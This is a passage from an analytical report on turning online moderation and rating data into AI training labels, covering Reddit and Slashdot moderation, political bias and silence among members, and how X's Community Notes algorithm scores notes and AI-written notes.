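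*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) analysed about 1.6 million of these ratings from two months in 2003. Meta-moderators called 92% of the decisions fair. However, 79% of the decisions had raised a comment's score, and people rarely object to praise. Meta-moderators agreed with 94% of the decisions to raise a score but only 77% of the decisions to lower one. Lowering a score is closer to removing a comment.

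Even 77% is far more support than members of r/ChangeMyView gave to most removals. But the two questions differ, because a person can call a decision fair even if they wouldn't have made it themselves. Slashdot's meta-moderators also saw the moderator's reason before they answered. Moderators they often rated as unfair could lose the right to moderate, which probably made the remaining moderators more alike.

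Meta-moderation identified bad decisions but did not reverse them. Even when at least two thirds of meta-moderators considered a decision unfair, another moderator later moved the score in the opposite direction less than half the time. Moderators corrected unfair decisions to lower a score more often when the comment was still easy to see. They corrected 57% of these decisions on comments with a score of 4, but only 25% on comments with a score of −1, which most readers never saw. Reddit hides removed comments from members completely, so moderators there probably correct mistaken removals even less often.

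### Keep the disagreement or resolve it?

A trainer has to turn a disputed case into a label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes hard labels, which record a single answer, from soft labels, which can record how opinion was divided. In the example of the filter and the two moderators, a hard label based on the last action is "remove". A soft label would be 67% "remove" if the filter counts as a vote, and 50% if only the moderators' decisions count.

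With a soft label q, training typically minimises this loss, where p is the model's predicted probability of removal:

loss = −[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals q, so a 50% label trains the model to predict 50%, while a hard label pushes its prediction towards 0% or 100%. The same applies to preference pairs. If judges are evenly split between two comments, a soft label trains a reward model to give both the same score. If three out of four judges prefer one comment, the ideal difference between the scores is log 3, or about 1.1 points, whereas a hard label would keep pushing the scores apart.

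*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that persistent disagreement often reflects real ambiguity instead of error. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) provides some experimental support. With soft labels, a model detected 71% of implicit arguments, the cases annotators disagreed about most, up from 61%. The researchers call the result preliminary because the two versions of the model also differed in their training objective.

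Results on hate speech are less encouraging. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), about 70% of a model's predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, whether it was trained on majority votes, soft labels or each annotator's labels separately. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on, but had less effect on how closely they agreed overall. Soft labels can make a model less certain without reliably teaching it what the minority objects to.

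A more basic problem is that moderation logs don't record votes. A moderator who agrees with a colleague's decision usually has no reason to act. One approval and one removal could therefore mean that a team is evenly divided or that one moderator disagrees with twenty others, so a 50% label would be a guess. Venire's panels would produce better soft labels because several moderators vote independently on the same comment.

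The right treatment also depends on why the actions conflict. If a filter removes a comment for containing the word "entrenched" and a human restores it, the filter was wrong. The trainer should use the human's decision, because a soft label would teach the model to be uncertain where no person was. If nobody has reviewed a filter's removal, the safest choice is to leave the comment out of the training data.

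Human moderators can disagree without either side being mistaken. While trying Venire, one moderator came across a comment calling another user a Marxist, and pointed out that some people would take this as an insult and others wouldn't mind. More votes would show how the team divides on that question. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs reclaimed by the people they target, likewise argues that moderation systems should treat disagreement within a community as a sign of multiple interpretations.

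A trainer could leave disputed cases out of the preference pairs for a model that writes comments, because the model can usually make its point in a way that no moderator would object to. But complaints about moderators and their policies are a prominent theme among the disputed comments that Alipour and colleagues analysed. Dropping every disputed case would remove many of the examples in which a moderator chose to keep criticism of moderators.

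## Moderators' politics and the members who stay silent

A moderation log records a dispute only when two moderators see a comment differently. A team that shares one political outlook could remove the other side's comments for years without a reversal, and its log would look like settled agreement. People have long suspected that this happens. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, an account of how online communities govern themselves, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) wrote that subreddit moderators frequently pushed their own political agendas by secretly deleting content.

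### Do moderators remove more of their opponents' comments?

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, tested for political bias in the moderation of local subreddits. They studied more than a hundred communities, according to Godfrey's (2024) interview with Huang, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. People mostly join a local subreddit because of where they live, so it should attract supporters of both parties, unlike a forum devoted to one candidate.

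The researchers estimated people's politics by combining natural language processing of what people wrote with network analysis of connections, such as those between people and communities. According to Dataconomy (2024), the study covered over 600 million comments and scored people from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat). The average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62.

Moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own, and Huang told Godfrey that moderators on both sides did this. The difference was statistically significant, but with this much data even a small difference would be, so a trainer can't tell from significance alone how many labels the bias affects.

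The gap between users and moderators is only four points, so on average a moderator who removes opposing comments is probably siding with most members against a minority rather than imposing an outsider's politics on everyone. Individual subreddits could differ a lot from that average.

### Rudeness, reports and intent

Moderators can remove more comments from one political side without being biased against it. *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit* (2024) examined over a million submissions and found that attacks on people's identities were associated with removal. If one side posts more of these attacks, it will lose more comments even when moderators apply the rule evenly. Similarly, conservative accounts on the major platforms may face more sanctions because they post more misinformation, as Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* explains.

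*Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, a study of YouTube comments, uses two criteria for bias. Independence requires the same removal rate for both political sides, while separation requires this only among comments that are alike in whatever could justify removal, such as hate speech.

Moderators can remove a larger share of one political group's comments even when they treat similar comments alike. In a hypothetical city subreddit, liberals write 800 comments, 80 of them insulting, and conservatives write 200, 40 of them insulting. The moderators remove half of all insulting comments and 5% of the rest, whoever wrote them. Conservatives lose 28 comments, or 14%, and liberals lose 76, or 9.5%. Conservative comments are about one and a half times as likely to be removed because a larger share of them are insulting.

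Being outnumbered may make people ruder. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) compared regulars in political subreddits with visitors who mainly belonged to other communities. In all but three of the subreddits, visitors were at least as toxic as regulars. Conservatives could therefore lose more comments in liberal forums, and liberals more in conservative ones, even if every moderator were neutral. Members' reports could have the same effect. If people mostly report comments they disagree with, a larger share of the minority's comments will reach the moderation queue, and a moderator who treats every reported comment alike will remove more of them.

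Comparing equally rude comments would address the first of these explanations, but a record of removals still can't establish intent. A moderator may sincerely read an opponent's sarcasm as trolling and an ally's as wit. Researchers could isolate the effect of politics by showing moderators pairs of comments that differ only in which party they mock, but even this experiment wouldn't show whether the moderators knew they were favouring one side.

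A biased label affects a model the same way whether or not the moderator intended the bias, so intent matters less to someone training a model than whether the community has openly taken a side. Members of a forum for one candidate's supporters presumably expect moderators to remove attacks on that candidate. A city's subreddit usually has no such stated norm, and a model trained on biased removals there could learn that one party's opinions are unwelcome.

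Filtering by tone doesn't fully solve this. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, found that removing toxic tweets also removes topics that people often discuss in toxic terms. The distortion was comparable to dropping 4 of 67 topics at random. They propose having a language model rephrase toxic tweets instead. A trainer could similarly pair a rude comment with a polite version of the same opinion, to train the model on tone and not politics.

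### What moderators and members want from a community

Moderators may also differ from members in how they think a community should be run. *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users in 2,151 subreddits about what they valued. Moderators gave more weight to diversity and less to democracy than other members did.

Moderators have a practical reason to be wary of democracy. *Governing for Free* (2022), a survey of Reddit moderators, found that those with more control over their community were more confident that its rule-making procedures were fair. The paper suggests that control protects them from users who act against the community's interests. However, moderators who made rules democratically identified more closely with their community.

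Treating a subreddit's rules as its members' collective decision assumes that members had a say in them, and moderators want members to have less say than the members themselves want. Moderators may still adopt norms that members would accept.

The survey is better evidence about Reddit as a whole than about any one subreddit, because so few people answered for each one. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) also criticises it for selection bias, since people who fill in questionnaires may not be typical. Still, surveys are hard to replace. Weld and colleagues tried to predict communities' values from features a program can measure, but reached an AUROC of only 0.667.

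### How members talk about their moderators

Members' comments about their moderators are a cruder measure than a survey, but they cover more communities. For *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), Weld, Leibmann and colleagues collected 1.89 million posts and comments in which people discussed their own subreddit's moderators between January 2020 and June 2021. A language model classified 9% as positive, 40% as negative and the rest as neutral. The model agreed with human labels 72% of the time, so the totals are more trustworthy than any single label.

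In subreddits with fewer than ten posts and comments a day, the positive share was about six times as large as in subreddits with more than 10,000, and the negative share was less than half as large. Research on removals favours big subreddits because they supply enough data. Chandrasekharan and colleagues, for example, kept only subreddits with at least 5,000 removals. The best-documented moderation decisions may therefore come from the subreddits where members like their moderators least.

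Stricter moderation was associated with more complaints in most kinds of subreddit, but not in news-sharing subreddits. The table shows what share of the talk about moderators was negative.

| Share of content that moderators removed | News subreddits | Other subreddits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 48% | 26% |
| 2–3% | 39% | 33% |

Readers of news forums may want moderators to keep out junk and abuse, so removals there may have more support from members. But the comparison is between different subreddits, and well-run news forums may simply have both stricter rules and happier readers.

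The researchers also looked at what happened after a team added a moderator. The positive share rose by 2.5 percentage points if the new moderator had been active in the subreddit and elsewhere on Reddit before being appointed, and stayed active in the subreddit afterward. It fell by half a percentage point if the new moderator met none of these conditions. Members may trust moderators who share their habits, or may just like people they already know. Recruiting in public, such as through applications or elections, was followed by more praise and more criticism.

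Moderators can delete complaints about themselves, which would make members look happier with them than they are. To check for this, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues recovered 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 other subreddit samples taken in 2017–18. The average subreddit had removed 102 items that didn't mention moderators for each one that did. They concluded that the missing complaints would make no substantial difference.

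That ratio can't settle the matter, because people rarely mention moderators in the first place. The relevant figure is the share of complaints that moderators remove. Suppose members write 100,000 comments, 200 of which mention moderators, and moderators remove 5,000 of the total. If one removal in 103 mentions moderators, they have removed about 49 of those 200 comments, or almost a quarter. Park and colleagues estimated that moderators removed 26% of comments abusing or criticising them.

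### Who keeps an opinion to themselves

Some opinions never reach the moderators because nobody posts them. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one cause, the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look rarer than it is and leads still more of them to keep quiet.

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) studied when members of twelve political subreddits keep their opinions to themselves. A language model proposed contentious topics with two opposing views on each, and active members checked that the topics belonged in the subreddit. Survey participants then picked the view they agreed with, estimated whether most members shared it, and rated how likely they would be to post it under their main account. The researchers dropped any answer in which the participant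 thought the view should not be allowed in the subreddit, so the results cover only silence about opinions that participants considered acceptable to post.

Participants were likely to post about half of the views they thought most members shared, but only 28% of the views they thought most members did not share. The gap was smaller for upvoting, which is anonymous. They were likely to upvote 83% of majority views and 65% of minority ones, and once the researchers adjusted for other factors, the difference could have been due to chance. Participants would still upvote 53% of the minority views they would not post. Votes may therefore represent quiet members better than posts do.

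These percentages come from 439 answers by just 58 people, all in the United States, who were predicting their own behaviour and guessing what other members thought. If many of them guessed wrong, as the landlords in the earlier example did, a view could go unposted even though most members held it.

Zhao and colleagues found that where the removal rate for posts was one standard deviation higher, participants rated themselves about 0.3 points less likely, on a seven-point scale, to share a minority view. The researchers had expected stricter moderation to make people with minority views feel safer. The removal rate made no clear difference to participants' willingness to share majority views. People may fear that moderators will remove their comment, or may interpret removals as political censorship when they can't see an explanation.

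With only twelve subreddits, something else about the strict ones could easily explain the link. r/changemyview and r/conspiracy were also the only two where some participants were more willing to post a view when it was unpopular than when it was popular. r/changemyview had the highest removal rate in the study (41.5%) and r/conspiracy had the lowest (16%). People expect to meet unusual opinions in both, so a forum's purpose may matter more than how much its moderators remove.

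### How past removals shape later evidence

Removing a comment can discourage later ones. Huang and colleagues matched people who had a comment removed with similar people who had not, and found that the first group later posted less about politics in the same subreddit. Other members with the same opinion see fewer people voicing it, conclude that they are outnumbered, and become less likely to post, and some eventually stop visiting.

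A hypothetical forum shows how this distorts the evidence. It has 600 liberal and 400 conservative members, who post and vote at about the rates Zhao and colleagues found for majority and minority views. Later, 100 conservatives leave.

| Conservative share of | Before | After 100 leave |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40% | 33% |
| People upvoting their own side | 34% | 28% |
| People posting their own side's view | 27% | 22% |

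The conservative share of posts in this forum falls from 27% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind. Someone who measures opinion by counting posts might conclude that the community was moving toward its moderators' politics. Real communities can shift in a similar way. Reddit became more polarized before the 2016 US election mostly because new users arrived, not because existing users grew more extreme, according to University of Toronto's *Influx of right-wing users led to much greater Reddit polarization*.

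Reports and votes change along with the membership. Once most conservatives have left, fewer people remain to report an insult aimed at conservatives, so it is less likely to enter the moderation queue. The remaining members vote down the few dissenting comments. New moderators often come from the active members, who now mostly agree with the existing moderators. A researcher studying the community at this point will find few disputes, and the votes will match the removals. Even a survey would show more support for the moderators than one done before the conservatives left, because it can only reach current members.

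The same pattern can have a more benign explanation. The University of Florida research mentioned earlier found that people broke fewer rules after a removal. Some of them may have come to see the point of the rule, while others may have obeyed it grudgingly or taken their arguments elsewhere. Any of these responses would leave fewer violations in the log. A community can also be better off without some of the people who leave, as r/AskHistorians was when strict moderation drove out Holocaust deniers.

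To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the people whose comments moderators removed, including those who left, and ask what they now think of the norm. A trainer who can't do that could at least compare early removals with later ones. If many members argued against a norm in the early log and none do in the later one, the trainer could check whether the same people are still posting. Looking for agreement across political camps, as Community Notes does, would give the remaining minority more weight, but it would still miss the judgments of people who have left.

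### Does staying amount to consent?

A defender of the moderators might welcome the sorting. Grimmelmann points out that subreddits make exit appealing, because users who dislike one can easily avoid it. People who want strict rules can gather in one place and people who want loose rules in another. From there it is a short step, which Grimmelmann doesn't take, to saying that those who stay have consented:

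1. Members know which norms the moderators enforce.
2. Anyone who objects could move to another subreddit at little cost.
3. People who object, and could move at little cost, do move.
4. Therefore the members who remain accept the norms.

The first premise is doubtful even for a well-run forum, given how far members of r/ChangeMyView underestimated removals under Rule 1. A person who stays without knowing about a norm hasn't accepted it. The defender could reply that members accept whatever the moderators decide, as a football player accepts the referee's calls. That may be true, but then members are consenting to an authority, and a player can accept a call they think is wrong.

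The second premise depends on what else is available. A member will stay as long as the forum, with its irritating norms, is still worth more to them than the best alternative:

burden of the norms < value of this forum − value of the best alternative + cost of moving

If two gardening subreddits are equally good and switching between them takes no effort, people who stay in one can't dislike its norms much more than the other's. Similarly, someone who knows both r/explainlikeimfive and r/nostupidquestions and asks a question in the stricter one has shown some preference for strictness.

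A large city's main subreddit is a much harder case. Someone who wants to know why the trains have stopped needs a forum with many local readers, and a new rival starts with none. Grimmelmann describes the same effect in fan fiction, where readers prefer a site with ten thousand stories to one with ten, and authors prefer the site with more readers. The right-hand side of the formula is then large, so a member could find the norms a heavy burden and still stay. Huang and colleagues found political bias in forums of this kind, so the argument from exit is weakest for the forums where a defender most needs it.

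People who object also have options between staying contentedly and leaving, which undermines the third premise. Of the 58 people in Zhao and colleagues' survey, 54 were active in more than one subreddit, and 42 remained in a subreddit despite holding at least one opinion that they thought most of its members didn't share. Someone like this can read the local news in one place and argue about politics in another, or post an unpopular view from a throwaway account, and neither would show up as an exit.

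*Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (2025) found that users of banned communities, which had at first aligned with far-right groups, shifted towards conservative subreddits around the 2016 election. Since these users had lost their old forum, their move is weak evidence of how many would leave one that was still open because they disliked its norms.

Members could also try to change the norms from within, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", as opposed to exit. *Effective Voice* (2020) argues that online communities rely heavily on exit and give members little effective voice. This makes staying harder to interpret, because if members can only stay or go, someone who dislikes one rule out of ten has no way to object to that rule alone. When moderators ask members about a rule, as they did at r/cybersecurity, the answers are direct evidence of what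 members think of it.

Even if all three premises held, accepting a norm would not amount to endorsing it. A tenant can sign a lease that bans pets without believing that people shouldn't keep pets. Departures also change the community. If everyone who objects to a norm leaves, those who remain may well endorse it, but their agreement is partly a product of the removals that drove the others out.

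## Community Notes: ratings that count agreement across camps

Removals can favour whichever side the moderators are on, and votes favour the side with more people. X, formerly Twitter, designed Community Notes so that neither advantage would be enough to decide what the public sees. Users write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a principle that researchers call bridging. Like a removal, a rating is a second-order judgment, but the ratings come from far more people, and X publishes them along with the code that processes them.

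### How a note reaches the public

*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that to join Community Notes, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's policies. New contributors can only rate notes until at least five of their ratings have matched a note's eventual verdict, so people who disagree with most verdicts rarely become writers.

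Raters mark a note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add tags that explain why, such as "good sources" or "note not needed". In the data Li and Bakker (2026) analysed in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 88% of ratings had at least one tag. Most comments in Reddit's moderation logs, by contrast, have no usable reason attached.

Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", which means only contributors can see it. X's program regularly recalculates the note's score. If the note becomes "Currently Rated Helpful", X shows it to everyone under the post. If it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", X hides it even from contributors unless they click on it. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become "Currently Rated Helpful" and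 five to become "Currently Rated Not Helpful". X normally stops recalculating the score after two weeks.

### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from politics

The program converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and then looks for the numbers that best predict them:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates. The two factors place raters and notes on a single line, and their product is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero. The note intercept, which serves as the note's helpfulness score, is the approval that remains once the program has accounted for generous raters and shared sides.

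X never asks contributors about their politics. The program infers the line from who agrees with whom, and in the United States it closely resembles the left-right divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other.

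Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the quantity that the program minimises:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The last two terms are the regularization, which penalizes large values. It penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so the program uses shared sides to account for ratings whenever the data allow it.

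Suppose ten people from the same camp have rated a note, and all marked it Helpful. Each has a rater factor of 1 and average generosity. The overall mean is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's data, so the note's intercept and factor have to account for the remaining 0.83. An intercept of 0.83 with a factor of 0 would fit these ratings perfectly, but so would an intercept of 0 with a factor of 0.83. We can't tell which is right from these ratings, because nobody from the other camp has rated the note. The program therefore uses the penalty to choose between the combinations that fit. The penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which gives a factor of about 0.69 and an intercept of about 0.14.

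That is far too low for publication. In the June 2025 version of the code that Truong and colleagues used, the basic rule requires a note intercept above 0.4 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes the same limit on the factor as part of the system a year later. X also applies several other checks, such as one on the raters' reliability.

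### Two notes with the same average

Now suppose 25 people rate each of two notes. Twenty belong to a larger camp with a rater factor of 1, and five to a smaller camp with a factor of −1. All are equally generous, and the overall mean is again 0.17. This example fixes the raters' positions to make the effect easier to see, whereas the real program estimates them at the same time as the notes' scores.

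| | Liked by one camp only | Liked by most of both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger camp | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note intercept | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Clears the 0.4 threshold | No | Yes |

These two notes would tie if ranked by average rating, but their intercepts differ because the intercept depends on how a rater halfway between the camps would probably rate the note. For the first note, the camps' averages are 1 and 0, so the halfway point is 0.5, and subtracting the overall mean leaves 0.33. For the second, both averages are 0.8, which leaves 0.63 before the penalty lowers it slightly. The first note would still have scored about 0.33 if 200 members of the larger camp had rated it instead of 20.

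The correction works because one camp supplied more raters than the other. If each had supplied the same number, the halfway point would equal the plain average, and two notes with the same average would have almost the same intercept. Only the limit on the factor would then count against the more partisan note.

The intercept also largely determines a note's status in the real system. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to X's public data, and their intercepts separated notes that X had rated Helpful from those it had rated Not Helpful with an AUROC of 0.993.

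### Who the raters are

By March 2025, 1.15 million people had rated at least one note, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. That is a far larger group than any subreddit's team of moderators. But the raters are volunteers, and X publishes nothing about their age, nationality or politics. Half of the raters had rated 29 notes or fewer. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, which exclude anyone with fewer than ten ratings, the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings.

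Nudo and colleagues tested whether these very active raters are also more partisan. They used 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts that other researchers had labelled Republican or Democratic. A Helpful rating on a note that called a Republican's post misleading counted as a signal against Republicans. Raters' overall leanings formed two groups, and the groups were much further apart among the most active raters than among the least active.

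Some of that difference may be statistical, since a leaning calculated from thousands of ratings is steadier than one calculated from thirty. The measure also can't distinguish partisanship from accuracy. A neutral person who saw more misleading posts from one party would appear to oppose that party.

Bridging needs people from both camps, so partisan raters are not a problem in themselves. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a smaller share of the published notes was unhelpful when raters were more polarized. A greater worry is that so few people supply most of the evidence. Notes that casual users would find pedantic can still score well if the most active members of both camps like them.

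### Most notes never get a verdict

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that called a post misleading, 12% had reached Helpful status by March 2025, 3% had reached Not Helpful, and the other 85% had no verdict. Notes about elections did worse than the average note from the same weeks in all four countries where the researchers compared them.

| Election | Election notes rated Helpful | All notes rated Helpful |
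|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. People have no political reason to defend a fake cryptocurrency giveaway. A training set of successful notes would therefore contain many good corrections of scams and relatively few on the subjects that divide people most.

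A missing verdict is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the camps disagreed or only that too few people rated the note. In June 2026, 54% of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. A trainer who treated every unpublished note as a bad example would repeat the mistake of treating every comment left up on Reddit as approved.

### Disagreement that doesn't run from left to right

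A single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by giving every rater and note a second factor and fitting the model to 213 million ratings. Adding factors always improves the fit, so they also hid some ratings from a later, smaller release of the data and tried to predict them. The typical error fell from 0.309 with one factor to 0.290 with two, but a third factor lowered it only to 0.289.

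Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest from the centre of the second line, while notes about immigration, which divide left from right more than any other subject, lie close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They also estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine. Positions on the second line improved these predictions more than positions on the first, so raters seem to differ in some stable way besides left and right.

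It is less certain that this difference is trust in institutions, because nobody asked the raters whom they trust. Part of it could be regional or linguistic. Also, the second factor in the test on COVID and Ukraine only loosely matched the second factor from the full data.

The second kind of disagreement strongly affects which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters between left and right. X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement of this second kind, but 11.7% of those with the most.

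Adding a second factor to X's program wouldn't be enough to get these notes shown, since their intercepts are also low in the two-factor model. The second factor would reveal that one group of raters likes them. For example, a note about vaccines might appeal to people on the left and right who trust health agencies, but annoy people on the left and right who don't. It would then have support across the political divide but not across the divide over trust in health agencies. X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient. We can't tell from the ratings which rule is better, because that depends on whose agreement should count.

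The main divide also varies by country. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared X's line with the politics of 13 countries, which they inferred from the members of parliament that people follow. The line tracked the main political divide fairly well in each country, but in Japan and Brazil that divide partly concerned attitudes towards elites. A Helpful note in Brazil therefore has support from a somewhat different pair of camps than one in the United States.

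In small languages, a shortage of raters limits the publication of notes more than how raters disagree. X published 7.8% of the Greek-script notes that Andreou and Sirivianos studied, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, but the median Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, and Hindi was the only one of the ten language groups still below the overall rate.

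### How a minority can sway the result

Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful by the algorithm's own standard. Each run had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as unevenly as on X. Even when every rater was honest, roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes went unpublished in most conditions. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, only 1.3% of the helpful notes went unpublished, which suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the failure to publish helpful notes.

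The researchers then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side only. Once these made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were also polarized or chose notes by political side, as few as 5% of these one-sided raters could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

X tries to filter out such raters by dropping people whose ratings match the eventual verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In a related simulation, where the bad raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, the filter worked until they made up about 12% of all raters. Beyond that, they could change the verdicts, and the filter no longer flagged them as unreliable.

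Five percent of the people who had rated by March 2025 would be about 58,000, a very large group to coordinate. But the simulation chose its bad raters at random, and a tenth of raters supply most of the ratings, so a smaller group of extremely active accounts might do similar damage.

Nudo and colleagues tested the influence of such accounts by rerunning X's code on all the ratings up to December 2025, leaving out just the ten most active of the 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 Helpful notes, 4,587 (3%) lost that status. In another run, they left out the 10,000 most active raters, about 0.8% of the total (the paper's own percentage is a hundred times too small). The set of Not Helpful notes then overlapped with the original set by only 69%.

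These results don't show that the ten raters were manipulating anything, because removing any very active rater leaves many notes with less evidence, and some would lose their status whatever that person's opinions were. Removing the same number of randomly chosen ratings and comparing the results would separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of losing those particular raters. The experiment does show that many verdicts are close calls, so a trainer would do better to use the intercept itself, which records how close each one was.

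### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the intercept to train language models. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X. Their method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. It has four steps:

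1. Train a reward model on past ratings, so that it can predict how different kinds of raters would rate a draft note.
2. Have the language model write a draft, and predict the ratings it would get from a varied group of people.
3. Calculate the note intercept from these predicted ratings.
4. Use the intercept as the reward, so that the language model learns to write notes that both camps would probably accept.

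They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains models to judge and propose research ideas with citations as the feedback.

An ordinary reward model learns a single set of preferences, often from a fairly small group of labelers. RLCF preserves the differences between raters until the last step. The intercept gives the larger camp no advantage for its size, whereas a reward based on total upvotes would push a model towards that camp's preferences.

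If the simulated raters are split equally between the two camps, though, the intercept is almost the same as the plain average, as in the example with 25 raters. A draft with predicted ratings of 1 from one camp and 0.4 from the other would earn the same reward as a draft with 0.7 from both. To prefer the second draft, a trainer would also have to penalise large note factors, as X's publication rule does.

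### AI writers on X

In September 2025 X began letting outside developers connect AI systems that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and only people can rate them. A new AI writer must first submit 50 test notes that pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, the number of notes it can propose each day depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. By Miller and colleagues' figures, human writers average 1.4%.

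Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, built the Community Writer, the largest of these AI writers. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, trained further on Community Notes data to write notes that people will find helpful. This is close to what Li and colleagues proposed, although it is unclear from the published description whether the reward is a predicted intercept.

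Other parts of the system also learn from past notes. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note from anyone. Another, also a specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether a draft will succeed. A third compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a known mistake. For the largest feed of posts, the system submitted notes on only 12% of the posts it had drafted notes for.

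In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of the ratings. It used relatively few ratings partly because a program checks incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The program considers which camps the first raters come from, but a few quick raters can still get a note deleted before most contributors have seen it.

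Since February 2026, X has also had a feature called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Do people find AI notes more helpful?

Li and Bakker, two of the researchers who proposed RLCF, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

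| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both human and AI notes, two thirds of the human notes came first. Early notes collect more ratings, and Li and Bakker explain that this also affects the score. The penalty on a note's intercept stays the same however many ratings it has, so a note with few ratings has less evidence to move its intercept away from zero.

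Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. They describe this as an advantage across the political spectrum, which overstates the result for right-leaning raters. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were tied in 71% of comparisons. The AI note was rated higher in 16% and the human note in 13%.

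The tags help explain the results. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources, and less often called them argumentative or biased. But when raters had reservations about a note, they tagged 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 26% of human ones. The AI writer often took jokes, satire and personal opinions for factual claims. It had learned more about how a correction should sound than about when people want one, which is probably harder to infer from the text of successful notes.

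This AI writer used ready-made models, GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, without any training on ratings, so the experiment doesn't test RLCF. Stronger models have come out since.

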